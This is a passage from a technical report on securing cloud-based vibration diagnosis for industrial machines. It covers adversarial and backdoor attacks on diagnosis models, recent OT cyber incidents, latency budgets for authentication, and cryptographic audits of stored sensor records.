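Timing is a bigger obstacle for a physical attacker. Chen and Yan calculated a separate change for each window after seeing it. The attacker would have to produce the change before the window was recorded, without knowing when it would start. A single pattern that works on every window would avoid this problem, but Chen and Yan did not test one.

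*Hierarchical Testing With Rabbit Optimization for Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that tests machine-health models with altered data that obeys physical constraints and resembles real data. These constraints rule out readings that no machine could produce, but a plausible signal still has to reach the sensor.

For now, adversarial attacks are mainly a threat from someone who can already alter data on the edge device, at the broker or in the cloud. That person could more easily substitute a recording of a healthy machine. A small perturbation is worth the extra effort only if the plant checks for substitution, for example by comparing the shaft speed or load in the signal with the drive's figures. A perturbed signal can pass such a check because it can keep the correct speed and load. Better checks for substitution could therefore make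 adversarial attacks more attractive.

### Poisoned training data

Poisoning corrupts a model before anyone uses it, and when a cloud pools many customers' data, the poisoned data could come from any of them. The simplest form is labelling data falsely. If a model learns from technicians' feedback, as Amazon Monitron's does, someone with a technician's login might be able to dismiss genuine warnings and so train the model to ignore them.

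In a backdoor attack, the model works normally until a particular pattern, called the trigger, appears in its input. It then gives the answer the attacker chose. Ordinary accuracy tests miss the backdoor because the test data does not contain the trigger.

*Backdoor Attacks on Time Series* (2022) distinguishes attackers who control the whole training procedure, attackers who can only add poisoned examples to the data, and attackers who alter the parameters of a finished model. In machine diagnosis, the first could be a vendor or its contractor, the second any customer who contributes data, and the third anyone with write access to the stored model.

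An attacker may need to poison only a small part of the training data. According to *End-to-End Anti-Backdoor Learning on Images and Time Series* (2024), many attacks work by poisoning less than 10% of it, and some attacks on image models need only 0.1%. For the example sensor, 0.1% is 86 seconds of readings a day. In a pool of a thousand similar sensors, the owner of one sensor supplies 0.1% of the data. The 0.1% figure comes from images and may not hold for vibration data.

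*BadTime* (2025) examines backdoors in models that forecast future readings, which some platforms use to predict wear. In its scenario, the victim uploads data to an outside training platform that the attacker controls. The attacker later triggers the backdoor by tampering with a few sensors or by falsifying their readings in transit. *TimeGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence, criticises this design for assuming that the attacker controls all input variables, since in practice these usually come from several sources. This criticism is weaker for machine diagnosis, where a single platform vendor often holds all of a machine's readings.

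A backdoor is in one respect easier to use on a real machine than an adversarial perturbation, because the attacker chooses the trigger before training and can pick one that is easy to produce later. But the evidence for machines is indirect. *TimeGuard* notes that most earlier backdoor studies on time-series classifiers used physiological or activity signals.

Vendors can keep a signed record of which customer supplied each training example, and retrain without a customer's data if it turns out to be poisoned. They can also use training methods designed to learn from poisoned data without learning the backdoor, such as the one that *End-to-End Anti-Backdoor Learning* tested on images and time series. Training a shared model without pooling the sites' data does not remove the problem, since a site can send poisoned model updates.

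### What has happened in plants

The industrial attacks reported in 2025 and 2026 were much cruder than the laboratory ones. The intruders mostly found equipment that was reachable from the internet or poorly protected, logged in and changed its settings. None of the reports below describes tampering with a diagnosis model. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because when a model misses a failing bearing, plant staff will probably assume the model made a mistake rather than suspect tampering.

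Attackers have falsified or altered the values that operators depend on. An alert from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, *Internet-accessible industrial control systems (ICS) abused by hacktivists*, describes three cases. Someone manipulated a tank gauge at an oil and gas company and set off false alarms. Tampering with pressure values at a water facility degraded the service. At a farm, someone changed the temperature and humidity levels of a grain-drying silo, which could have become dangerous.

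Physical damage seems to be less common. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *A Brief Overview of the Main Incidents in Industrial Cybersecurity. Q4 2025* (2026) describes a rare case in which attackers burst a pipe in the Danish city of Køge by tampering with a water supplier's controls.

But the attacks are spreading. Viakoo's *Daily OT Security News* (2026) reports that attacks hit more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota on July 26 and 27, 2026, and that several utilities had trouble with automated controls. Unit 42's *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026) describes a campaign against water utilities' internet-exposed controllers. The Hacker News' *Iran-Linked Hackers Escalate Campaign...* (2026) reports that Iran-linked hackers have moved from one manufacturer's equipment to several. In a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training company, a third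 of organisations that run operational technology (OT) reported incidents, and the survey recorded its largest one-year increase (Muncaster, 2026, *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*).

The attacks on refrigeration in autumn 2026 are a closer parallel to attacks on machine diagnosis, because suppliers often monitor and adjust refrigeration remotely. In October, attackers triggered the defrost function at hundreds of French supermarkets and spoiled fresh food, as Martin (2026) reports in *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets*. Bosch (2026) later put the number of stores at about 700 in *French Supermarket Cyberattack Exposes Potential Risks for U.S. Grocers*. The owner of two of the chains said that Danfoss, the Danish manufacturer, managed the affected systems. When Martin wrote, Danfoss had not confirmed that its systems were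 the target.

By November, attacks on refrigeration controllers had reached 12 European countries, and some controllers had been set as high as 50°C, according to The Hacker News' *U.S. Agencies Warn Refrigeration Controller Attacks Could Cause Fires and Inventory Losses* (2026). The French blood service said that an incident at one of its refrigeration suppliers had raised the temperature and defrost settings at three plasma stores.

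Martin notes that researchers at the security company Claroty had earlier demonstrated a worse attack on Danfoss controllers, in which a compromised controller could switch off the cooling while still reporting normal temperatures to staff. Nobody knows whether the October attackers used the same flaws. A separate thermometer would expose this deception, but encrypting or signing the controller's messages would not, because the controller itself produces the false readings.

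Suppliers are attractive targets because they can have access to many plants. The security company Dragos counted 1,140 ransomware incidents at industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026, and 117 of them hit engineering firms, system integrators and equipment makers, according to Viakoo. Such companies typically hold maintenance logins and design data, but the count does not measure how many attacks spread to customers.

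In Poland, attackers reached a heat and power plant through a network that another company ran. On December 29, 2025, the plant, which supplies heat to about 50,000 people, lost its steam turbine and water treatment system. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces the attack back to a wind farm, whose internet-facing Fortinet gateway allowed remote logins without a second factor. In June 2026, another campaign collected more than 86,000 working logins for Fortinet devices, according to Viakoo.

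A cellular router at the wind farm was connected to a private mobile network that the grid operator managed. That network let any connected device contact any other, so the attackers could scan it and find a controller at the heat and power plant that still had its default password. They used this controller to enter the plant's OT network, explored it for a week, then stopped the turbine and water treatment controllers and locked them with a password. The operators restored the equipment quickly, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

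CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack by this route and believes many other countries have similar network configurations. It advises plants to trust a private mobile network no more than the internet if they cannot control or verify its settings. The same caution makes sense for a private link that a machine builder or maintenance firm provides for its sensors.

The plant at first blamed a contractor's engineers, because maintenance work was under way that morning. Its operators then reset the controllers to get the plant running again, which erased the controllers' logs. The attackers wrecked the controller they had used to get in and reset the wind farm's gateway. But they could not reach the mobile network operator's logs, which helped CERT Polska work out how they had got in.

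## How fast must a diagnosis arrive, and how much delay does security add?

A real-time system must meet its deadline every time, so a fast average is not enough. In *Benchmarking NIST-Standardised ML-KEM and ML-DSA on ARM Cortex-M0+*, Chhetri, Dhakal and Gautam (2026) timed ML-DSA, the post-quantum standard for digital signatures, on a microcontroller that costs about a dollar. ML-DSA builds a candidate signature and, if it fails a test, discards it and tries again. The number of attempts varies at random and averages 4.25. Over 10,000 signatures, the average time was 183 ms, but one in a hundred took longer than 584 ms and the slowest took 1,157 ms.

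Signing time has no fixed upper limit because the signer repeats until an attempt succeeds. Each attempt succeeds with a probability of 1/4.25, or 23.5%, so the chance of needing more than n attempts is 0.765ⁿ. That is about 1% for 17 attempts and one in a million for 52. In measurements by Chhetri and colleagues, the slowest of 100 signatures, a common sample size, took less than half as long as the slowest of 10,000.

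Engineers therefore have to decide how often a system may miss its deadline. The example sensor fills 506,250 windows a day, so a service that is on time for 99.99% of them is late about 51 times a day.

### Deadlines from milliseconds to weeks

Motion control has the shortest deadlines in a plant. Controllers that coordinate the axes of a robot or machine tool exchange commands every 0.5 to 2 ms, according to the industrial-network requirements of 3GPP, the mobile-network standards body.

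Electrical protection is almost as fast. When a current surges, a protection device has to tell a circuit breaker to open before the equipment burns. *Caching-based Multicast Message Authentication in Time-critical Industrial Control Systems* (Tefek, Esiner and colleagues, 2023) cites engineering guidelines that allow 1 to 2 ms for this, including network and processing delays. *Evaluation of Real-Time Mitigation Techniques for Cyber Security in IEC 61850* (Herath, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a limit of 3 ms for the most urgent messages in IEC 61850, the standard for communication in substations.

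An emergency vibration trip, which stops a turbine or compressor before it destroys itself, has more time. Under API 670, the oil industry's standard for machinery protection, vibration must stay high for one to three seconds before the machine trips, so that a brief spike does not stop a healthy machine.

The deadline for an operator alarm depends on the fault and on how far away the operator is. If an overheating bearing will fail in 20 minutes and the operator needs 15 to reach the pump and stop it safely, the alarm must arrive within five minutes.

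Wear prediction is the slowest task. Guidance on AI in operational technology from CISA and ASD's ACSC (Australia's national cyber security centre) gives a fictional example of a plant that wants to detect generator failures 30 days in advance.

### Adding up the delay

A latency budget divides the time between a physical event and the response among the steps in between:

delay = filling the window + edge processing + upload + queueing + model run + security checks + return

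For the example sensor, the first term is 2,048 ÷ 12,000 = 0.171 seconds. This wait can double if a fault starts just after a window opens, because the model may not recognise the fault until the next window, when all the readings are faulty. Starting each window halfway through the previous one cuts the longest wait from 0.34 to 0.26 seconds, but the model has to run twice as often.

The table adds up the delays for a cloud 1,000 km away and a 10 Mbit/s line. Sending a raw window of 12,288 bytes takes 9.8 ms, and the signal takes roughly another 10 ms to reach the cloud. The times for edge processing, queueing, the model and the security checks are assumptions, which a plant should replace with its own measurements. The bad case for upload and return assumes that the network loses a packet and the sender waits 200 ms before resending it.

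| Step | Ordinary window | Bad moment |
|---|---|---|
| Filling the window | 171 ms | 341 ms |
| Edge processing | 2 ms | 10 ms |
| Upload | 20 ms | 220 ms |
| Queueing in the cloud | 10 ms | 500 ms |
| Model run | 5 ms | 20 ms |
| Security checks | 1 ms | 5 ms |
| Return | 10 ms | 210 ms |
| Total | 219 ms | 1,306 ms |

The longest delays will rarely coincide, but a guarantee has to allow for the possibility. A plant that wants to know its own worst case should time round trips for weeks, since the longest time recorded tends to increase with the number of measurements, as it did with the signatures.

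Filling the window with readings takes 78% of the ordinary total delay, so a faster network connection would help little. Moving the cloud from 1,000 km away to the other side of the Atlantic would add only 50 to 60 ms, since a round trip between London and New York typically takes 70 to 80 ms. A shorter window would save more time but give the model less data. A window of 256 readings, for example, takes 21 ms to fill, and the shaft makes less than two thirds of a turn in that time.

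| Task | Deadline | Can a cloud 1,000 km away meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Motion control | 0.5 to 2 ms per cycle | No |
| Electrical protection | 1 to 3 ms | No |
| Emergency vibration trip | 1 to 3 s | Usually, but without a guarantee |
| Operator alarm | Minutes | Yes, while the link works |
| Wear prediction | Days to weeks | Yes, even after a day without a link |

Distance alone rules out the first two. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so a computer that must answer within 3 ms can be at most 300 km away, there and back, even if it calculates instantly. The vibration trip must work when the network is down, so it belongs in dedicated hardware beside the machine, although the ordinary total of 0.22 seconds looks fast enough.

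### What authentication costs

Checking a message authentication code is far quicker than checking a digital signature. On a small single-board computer, Tefek and colleagues checked a code in 4 microseconds and a signature made with ECDSA, a common elliptic-curve scheme, in 2.5 ms. The signature check alone would take longer than a 2 ms protection deadline allows, but it hardly matters for a diagnosis, because 2.5 ms is 1.5% of the time the sensor needs to record one window of data.

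Post-quantum signatures can be a burden if the sensor's own microcontroller has to make them. *Post-Quantum Authentication of IoT Data on Ethereum* (Sie, 2026) collected published timings for the Cortex-M4, a common microcontroller core, at 168 MHz. ML-DSA took 23 ms per signature with 44 kB of working memory and 72 ms with 5 kB. Falcon, which makes smaller signatures, took about 80 ms. SLH-DSA, which relies only on hash functions, took 2.2 or 46 seconds, depending on the version.

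A microcontroller that signs every window of the example sensor has 171 ms for each signature. The cheap microcontroller that Chhetri and colleagues tested needs 183 ms on average, so it would fall further behind with every window. They used unoptimised reference code, and optimised code might be fast enough. The Cortex-M4 with little memory could keep up, but it would spend 42% of its time signing, and a run of failed signing attempts would sometimes delay the next window.

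The plant could also leave the signing to a larger edge device. Sie measured 0.061 ms for an ML-DSA signature on one core of a server processor. At that speed, signing every window from a thousand sensors would take up about a third of the core. But the data would travel unsigned from the sensor to the edge device, so an intruder could alter it before it is signed.

Signing one hash for many windows saves time as well as bandwidth. In a design that Sie tested, each device signs once for every 100 records. For the example sensor, 100 windows take 17 seconds, so even a 183 ms signature would use only about 1% of the microcontroller's time. However, the first window in each batch waits 17 seconds for its signature. To avoid delaying the diagnosis, a plant can also put an authentication code on each window. The platform then checks the code and runs the model immediately, and the signature arrives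 later as evidence for any dispute.

### Experiments on a time-critical protocol

Herath and colleagues tested security checks under much tighter deadlines, on the GOOSE messages that protection devices broadcast over a substation's local network under the IEC 61850 standard. GOOSE has no built-in security, so anyone on that network can send a false command to open a breaker. The researchers built a simulated protection device, attacked it in four ways and measured how long each defence took.

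Checking an authentication code took 0.38 ms on average and 0.64 ms at most. Checking message numbers and timing against a set of rules took 0.25 ms on average and 0.40 ms at most. Doing both took 0.54 ms on average and 0.88 ms at most.

The code check stopped forged messages and withstood a flood of 1,000 false messages a second, but it accepted a replayed message because the code on it was genuine. The rules caught the replay because its number was out of order, but they accepted a forged message with the right number, and the flood caused them to reject genuine messages. Running the code check first and the rules second stopped all three attacks.

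In the fourth attack, the attacker dropped messages in transit. The rules detected the gap, but checks cannot recover lost messages.

Herath and colleagues estimate that security adds less than 2 ms, including the time to make the code, and conclude that it fits the 3 ms limit. The fit would be much tighter under the 1 to 2 ms limit that Tefek and colleagues cite. A code takes only microseconds to calculate, so most of the measured time probably went on moving messages through the test software, and dedicated hardware should be faster. The maximum that Herath and colleagues report is only the delay of the slowest message they observed, so others could be slower.

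### Preparing the check in advance

When one device broadcasts to many, a shared key lets any receiver impersonate the sender. If each receiver has its own key, the sender must calculate a separate code for each one, and a substation can have hundreds of receivers. Signatures avoid this problem but are too slow.

Tefek and colleagues do the slow part before the event. A protection message has only a few possible contents, such as "breaker open" or "breaker closed". The sender lists the likely messages, adds a random number to each, and combines their hashes in pairs until a single hash remains. It sends this final hash to the receivers, protected by an authentication code. When something happens, the sender transmits the actual message, its random number and the few hashes needed to recalculate the final hash. If the result matches the hash sent earlier, the message is genuine.

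Preparing 32 possible messages took 210 to 250 microseconds, fast enough for a device that sends 4,000 messages a second. After the event, the sender had nothing left to calculate, and the receiver needed a few microseconds. Placing urgent messages closer to the final hash gives the receiver fewer steps to calculate.

The method works only for predictable messages, because each additional yes-or-no field doubles the number of possibilities. A raw window contains 98,304 bits, so nobody could prepare for every window a sensor might record. A diagnosis is different. A model with ten possible answers needs a list of only ten messages, plus the machine's name and a counter. A platform could prepare its alerts this way, though few alerts are urgent enough to need it. (Storage audits also rely on work done beforehand, since the owner calculates the tags before uploading the data.)

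### Should a plant act before the check is complete?

A plant can check a message before acting on it, or act at once and check afterwards. Checking first prevents a forged command from taking effect, but it also delays every genuine command, and an attacker who can slow down the check can slow down the plant's response.

In delayed key disclosure, the sender attaches a code made with a key that nobody else knows yet, and reveals the key a little later so that receivers can check the code. Receivers must reject any message that arrives after the key is public, since anyone could have forged it by then, so their clocks must roughly agree with the sender's. One code serves any number of receivers, and messages don't need slow individual signatures. But even under ideal conditions, at 4,000 messages a second, the key comes 250 microseconds after the message. Tefek and colleagues consider a wait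 of several message intervals too long for protection, so they used delayed disclosure only for the final hash, which the sender transmits before the event.

Progressive authentication codes are a compromise for slow wireless links. Each message carries a short code that gives weak protection immediately, and later messages strengthen it. According to *Take a Bite of the Reality Sandwich* (2021), lost packets badly weaken this protection because each message depends on neighbouring messages arriving, and an attacker can cause losses by jamming.

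A plant can compare expected costs to decide whether to act on a message before checking that it is genuine. Suppose a fraction p of messages are false, acting on a false one costs F, and delaying a genuine one costs D. Acting first is cheaper if p × F is less than (1 − p) × D. If stopping a healthy machine costs €20,000 and waiting a minute for the check costs €50 in extra wear, acting first is cheaper only if fewer than about one alert in 400 is false. This calculation underestimates the cost of acting first, because p will rise once attackers learn that the plant acts on unchecked messages.

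For most diagnoses, the platform can show the technician an alert immediately and mark it as unchecked, because reading an alert does no damage. The plant can then require a complete check before anyone stops the machine or changes a setting. Most diagnoses can also wait for slower protection such as homomorphic encryption, which can lengthen a model run from milliseconds to seconds or longer.

### Splitting the work between plant and cloud

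Because a distant cloud may not answer quickly, many designs keep urgent processing in the plant. *Edge-Computing Architectures for Internet of Things Applications* (Hamdan, Ayyash and Almajali, 2020) gives four reasons for processing data near its source: delay, bandwidth, the limited batteries of small devices, and the need for a permanent connection.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Real-time fault detection for IIoT facilities...*, describe a typical way to split the work between an edge device and the cloud. The edge device sends readings to the cloud, which trains a neural network on them and sends back the trained parameters. The edge device then looks for faults by itself. When it finds one, it reports it to the cloud and prompts the local controller to start an emergency response.

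On a public fault database, the model was 99.6% accurate but found only 77.6% of the faults, and 89.8% of its alarms were correct. If these are simple counts over all the test samples, about 1.3% of the samples were faulty, and a program that always answered "no fault" would have been 98.7% accurate. The figure that matters to a plant is therefore the 77.6%, because the model would miss more than a fifth of the faulty samples. The model has more chances to detect a fault that lasts for many samples, provided it does not make the same mistake each time.

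If the edge device takes 20 ms to run the model, running it in the plant cuts the example sensor's delay only from 219 ms to 193 ms in the ordinary case. In the bad case, the delay falls from 1.3 seconds to about 0.4 seconds, because no packets can be lost on the internet and the data does not have to queue behind other customers' data.

The split also creates security problems. The vendor's model sits on a device in the customer's plant, where someone could copy it. The edge device must also check that each new set of parameters comes from the vendor, for instance by verifying a signature. Because these updates are rare, even a slow signature scheme is fast enough.

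CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that AI systems may not meet the strict timing requirements of OT, and that this matters more if the AI takes part in control. They advise plants to limit AI's active control unless a person is involved, and to ask vendors whether their products can work without a constant cloud connection. They also prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out, so that the AI system needs no permanent access to the plant's network.

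### When the link fails

A cloud outage delays diagnoses for as long as it lasts. In October 2025, a fault in AWS's internal address system disrupted its Northern Virginia region for about 15 hours. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) describes a Microsoft outage in November that lasted more than 24 hours, and a six-hour failure at Google's London region in October. The Google outage began with a fault in an underground power cable, and a badly configured industrial controller helped keep the power off. In March, drone strikes damaged AWS data centers in both the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, so a customer with a main site in one country and a backup in the other could have lost both sites.

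Most of the reported effects concern offices, banks, courts and hospitals rather than factories. The day after the Microsoft outage began, Robinson (2026), in *Microsoft outage hits global food and drink*, quoted a senior source at a large British fresh-food supplier who expected companies to keep fulfilling orders, because many use their own systems for that, but to have trouble communicating about them. Utzke (2026) argues in the trade magazine Automation World that tight dependence on the cloud can turn a routine failure into a severe disruption of operations (*Last Week's Email Outage Exposes A Dangerous Weakness In Enterprise-Cloud Infrastructure*).

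On November 13, 2026, an automatic dosing system at a hotel near Cologne, Germany, pumped far too much chlorine into the pool, as Sharma (2026) reports in *Last week's Microsoft Outlook outage...*. The hotel's monitoring system detected the problem and emailed a warning, but a Microsoft Outlook outage kept it from arriving. Staff learned of the fault only when guests had trouble breathing. Fifteen people needed medical assessment, and four went to hospital. The cloud service only had to deliver the warning, since Microsoft's software did not control the dosing, as Wilkins (2026) notes in *Microsoft’s Mega Outage Reportedly Caused 15 Hotel Guests to Be Poisoned*.

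The same thing could happen to a plant that runs its diagnosis entirely on site but sends its alerts by email. An alert about anything dangerous should therefore have a second route that does not share a provider with the first, such as a siren or a text message from a modem in the plant. If nobody acknowledges the alert within a few minutes, the system can call someone else. If the machine can harm people, a local switch should stop it without waiting for anyone to read a message.

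The plant can detect a broken link when the platform's regular status messages stop arriving. If the platform sends one every five minutes, detection may take five minutes, and the latency budget should include this time too.

CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend that any process using AI be able to fall back on conventional automation or manual control. For the example sensor, the edge device could compare the overall vibration level with a fixed limit. This would miss many early bearing faults but still catch a machine that was shaking badly. They also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. A plant can test this by disconnecting the cloud for a day and checking whether its technicians still notice a fault.

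The edge device also has to store readings during an outage. A day of raw data from 100 example sensors takes up 622 GB, which fits on an ordinary disk. On a 100-megabit line, live readings already use 58 megabits a second, so sending the backlog over the remaining 42 would take almost 33 hours. The edge device should send live windows first and use the remaining capacity for the backlog, because sending the oldest readings first would make every diagnosis during that time out of date.

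## How can a plant check that the cloud has kept its records intact?

An edge device usually deletes each day's readings after uploading them, to make room for the next day's, so the cloud may hold the only copy. Nobody may open that copy until a bearing fails months later and an insurer asks for the earlier vibration readings. By then it may be too late to replace anything missing. Ateniese, Burns and colleagues point out in *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession* that a storage provider may hide a loss to protect its reputation, or delete files that nobody opens and resell the space. An intruder in the plant's account might also alter only a few windows of data.

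A storage audit checks a random sample of the data because downloading all of it can take too long. For example, a day of raw data from 100 sensors would take almost 14 hours to download on a 100-megabit line.

### Having the data and being able to get it back

Two papers from 2007 started this field. In *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores*, Ateniese and colleagues (2007) had the owner calculate a tag for each block of data, upload the data and tags, and keep only a small key. Later the owner picks some blocks at random, and the server has to prove that it still has them. The proof is short, and the owner can check it without a copy of the data.

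Juels and Kaliski (2007), in *PORs*, proposed a stronger check than a possession audit, called a proof of retrievability, which has to show that the owner can recover the entire file. A server that has lost one block in a million will pass almost every possession audit, even though that block is gone. The owner therefore adds an error-correcting code before uploading the file, meaning extra blocks from which missing ones can be rebuilt. Small losses can then be repaired, and the audit detects losses too large to repair. Shacham and Waters (2013), in *Compact Proofs of Retrievability*, state the strict requirement that it must be possible to extract the data from any server that passes the check.

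*Enabling Public Auditability and Data Dynamics for Storage Security in Cloud Computing* describes Juels and Kaliski's original method, which hides special blocks called sentinels at random places in an encrypted file. The server cannot tell them from ordinary blocks, so if it deletes much of the file, it will delete some sentinels too. Asking for a sentinel reveals its location, so each one works only once, and the owner must decide at the start how many audits there will be. A cloud model cannot read an encrypted file, so this method suits an archive copy better than the records used for diagnosis.

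### An audit step by step

Shacham and Waters designed tags that anyone with the owner's public key can check, so the plant can leave the checking to an auditor. Wang, Chow and colleagues built an audit on these tags in *Privacy-Preserving Public Auditing for Secure Cloud Storage*. The calculations take place in a group, a set of elements that can be multiplied together. Raising an element to a power is easy, but finding the power from the result is practically impossible.

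1. The plant chooses a secret number x and publishes two fixed elements, g and u, and the public key K = g^x.
2. It splits the record into blocks and treats each block as a number, mᵢ. The tag for block i is σᵢ = (H(i) · u^mᵢ)^x, where H(i) is a hash of the record's name and the block's number. The plant uploads the blocks and the tags.
3. To start an audit, the auditor picks blocks at random and sends the server a list of pairs (i, vᵢ), each made up of a block number and a random multiplier.
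4. The server multiplies each block by its multiplier and adds up the results: M = Σ vᵢ·mᵢ. It combines the tags in the same way: S = Π σᵢ^vᵢ. It sends back M and S.
5. The auditor calculates A = (Π H(i)^vᵢ) · u^M and checks whether e(S, g) = e(A, K).

The function e, called a pairing, takes two group elements and lets an exponent move from one to the other, so that e(A^x, g) = e(A, g^x).

The final equation holds for an honest server. Raising a tag to the power vᵢ gives (H(i)^vᵢ · u^(vᵢ·mᵢ))^x. When the server multiplies these together, the exponents of u add up to M, so S = A^x. Then e(S, g) = e(A^x, g) = e(A, g^x) = e(A, K). The auditor needs no copy of the data because A depends only on the block numbers, the multipliers and M.

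To see why cheating fails, suppose the two chosen blocks are 5 and 8, and the multipliers are 2 and 3. The correct M is 2 × 5 + 3 × 8 = 34. If someone has changed the 8 to a 9, the server gets 37, which doesn't match the tags, and making a tag for the 9 would require the secret x. A server that has lost the 8 can't reuse an answer it computed earlier, because the multipliers change with every audit.

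The multipliers are essential. Ateniese and colleagues also describe a faster audit that sets every multiplier to 1, but they warn that it proves only that the server can produce the sum of the blocks. Months after releasing the paper in 2007, the group corrected the proof for the publicly checkable version of its first scheme by limiting the size of the blocks.

### Hiding the readings from the auditor

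In the audit described so far, the auditor can work out the readings. Suppose the first answer for two blocks is 34 with multipliers 2 and 3, and the next is 45 with multipliers 1 and 5. The auditor can solve the two equations to find that the blocks are 5 and 8. An auditor who repeats this often enough could reconstruct the plant's vibration data.

Wang, Chow and colleagues prevent this by having the server mask M. The server picks a random number r and calculates R = e(u, K)^r. It hashes R to get a number γ, then sends μ = r + γ·M in place of M, along with S and R. The auditor checks a slightly longer equation:

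R · e(S^γ, g) = e((Π H(i)^vᵢ)^γ · u^μ, K)

This is the earlier equation with both sides raised to the power γ and multiplied by R. Since R equals e(u^r, K), the exponents of u on the right add up to γ·M + r, which is μ. The auditor cannot recover M from μ without knowing r. The server cannot use r to cheat, because it must fix R before it can know γ.

An auditor can still use S to test a guess at a block's contents. This may be practical for plant data because sensor readings are not random. In the basic version by Wang, Chow and colleagues, a block holds 20 bytes, or ten of the example sensor's readings. If the machine is stopped and each reading takes one of four values, the block has only about a million possible values, which a computer could try. Wang, Chow and colleagues consider guessing impractical because they count all of the roughly 2^160 values a block can have. The server can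 make guessing harder by refusing audits of only a few blocks. They also give a slightly less efficient version that masks S as well and leaks nothing.

### What an audit costs

Wang, Chow and colleagues tested their audit on 1 GB of random data, running the server's part on a rented Amazon machine. Checking 460 blocks took the server 335 ms and the auditor 531 ms, of which masking took only about 2 ms and 4 ms respectively. The server's answer was 160 bytes. The tags took up as much space as the data. Using one tag for every 200 bytes reduced the tags to 10% of the data's size but increased the answer to 1,420 bytes.

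Ateniese and colleagues use more compact tags, each 128 bytes long and covering a 4 kB block. For the example sensor, these tags add 194 MB a day, or 3%. Disk reads, rather than cryptography, limited the speed of their audits.

Creating the tags takes much longer than checking them. The workstation that Wang, Chow and colleagues used could tag 9 to 17 kB a second, while the example sensor produces 72 kB a second. It would take four to eight such processors to keep up with one sensor. Newer processors are faster, and they can split the work because each tag is independent of the others.

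The test also used 80-bit security, which is below current standards, so a real system would need larger numbers and more time. A large quantum computer could calculate x from the public key, and a server that knew x could make valid tags for false blocks. For records that must last as long as the machine, the plant should therefore keep separate evidence that relies only on hashes.

### What a random sample catches

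Suppose a share c of the blocks is missing or altered. The chance that one randomly chosen block is good is 1 − c, and the chance that t of them are all good is (1 − c)^t. The audit therefore detects the problem with probability

1 − (1 − c)^t

If 1% of a record's blocks are bad, checking 300 blocks at random finds at least one bad block 95% of the time, and checking 460 does so 99% of the time, since 0.99^460 is just under 0.01. These chances do not depend on the size of the record, so 460 checks work as well on a year of data as on an hour, provided the same share of blocks is bad.

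A day of readings from the example sensor fills 1,518,750 blocks of 4,096 bytes, and one window fills three of them. The table shows what an audit of that day's readings would detect.

| Altered part of the day | Share of blocks | Chance that 460 checks catch it | Checks needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.4 minutes | 1% | 99% | 460 |
| 5 minutes | 0.35% | 80% | about 1,300 |
| 1 minute | 0.07% | 27% | about 6,600 |
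| One window (0.17 seconds) | 0.0002% | 0.09% | about 1.2 million |

An audit would catch one falsified window about once in 1,100 attempts. A plant that audited the same day's record every night would need three years on average to catch it. If the plant put a year of readings into one record, each audit would be 365 times less likely to catch it.

Whether this matters depends on what the attacker wants. To hide a growing fault from a model that sees every window, someone would have to alter most of the day's data, and any audit would detect the change. Any audit would also detect a provider deleting old files to save money. But a person who wants to shift the blame for a breakdown may need to rewrite only the last minute before it, and a single audit would miss that change almost three times out of four.

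### Checking a window when someone reads it

Before uploading a window, the edge device adds a signature or authentication code to it. The plant can then detect a change to that window by checking the signature or code whenever anyone reads the window. The signature or code should cover the sensor's name as well as the counter that guards against replays. Otherwise, the cloud could return a genuine window from another sensor.

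An authentication code is enough for the plant's own checks if only the plant holds the key. Either kind of check detects a falsified window every time, no matter how many other windows the cloud holds.

This protection fails if someone steals the key. It also doesn't cover windows that nobody reads, so a plant might not discover that a month of records was deleted until it needs them. A plant needs both sampling, which finds large losses early, and checking records as they are read, which catches small changes before anyone relies on them.

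An error-correcting code can also repair small changes. If the plant adds eight extra blocks to every group of 100, it can use tags or authentication codes to find the bad blocks and rebuild up to eight per group from the rest. The extra blocks add 8% to the stored data, or about 500 MB a day for the example sensor.

An attacker who knew which blocks belonged to the same group could cause permanent damage by destroying nine of them. Ateniese and colleagues therefore use a secret key to choose the members of each group, then shuffle and encrypt the extra blocks. The original readings stay in order and unencrypted, so a cloud model can still use them. An attacker who altered five minutes of readings would have to hit nine blocks in one group by luck to cause permanent damage, and the chance of that is less than one in 500,000. The extra blocks depend on readings from across the file, so the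 plant must finish a file, such as one day's readings, before calculating them.

### Records that grow

A plant adds readings every second, so it has more hashes to keep every day. A hash tree reduces one sensor's daily 16 MB to 32 bytes. It combines the hashes in pairs, as in the prepared messages for electrical protection, until only one, the root, is left.

Wang, Wang and colleagues illustrate this with eight pieces of data. To prove that the second is genuine, the server sends it with the hash of the first, the combined hash of the third and fourth, and the combined hash of the last four. The reader uses these to recalculate the root and compares it with the trusted one. Proving that one of a day's 506,250 windows is genuine takes 19 hashes, or 608 bytes. A year of daily roots takes less than 12 kB, small enough to email to the insurer.

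Storing roots elsewhere also limits the damage if someone steals the signing key. A thief who gets the key in June can sign false readings from then on, but changing a window from May would produce a root that doesn't match the one the insurer already has.

An append-only log extends the idea over time. Suppose the plant builds a tree from its daily roots. The tree's root after eight days is the hash of its four-day root together with the combined hash of days five to eight. The cloud can prove that it has only added to the log by sending that combined hash. Anyone who kept the four-day root can then hash the two together and compare the result with the eight-day root. If someone had changed day two, the roots would not match. Public logs of website certificates work this way. The plant and the insurer must still compare their roots now and then, because the cloud could show each of them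 a different log.

The tags described above include the block's number. If that number is the block's position in the file, inserting a block that arrives late after an outage changes the number of every block after it, and the plant has to recalculate all their tags. The plant can avoid this by numbering blocks by the sensor's counter, which leaves a gap for the late blocks.

Maintenance notes are different because people correct them. Wang, Wang and colleagues leave the block number out of the tag and use a hash tree to prove each block's position. The cost is a longer answer. In a record of 1.5 million blocks, 460 checks could require over 300 kB of hashes, compared with 160 bytes for the simpler audit. The auditor must also know the latest root, or the cloud could pass the audit with last month's version. To audit older versions too, the auditor can keep the root of each one. (Audits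 of records that several companies write need further safeguards.)

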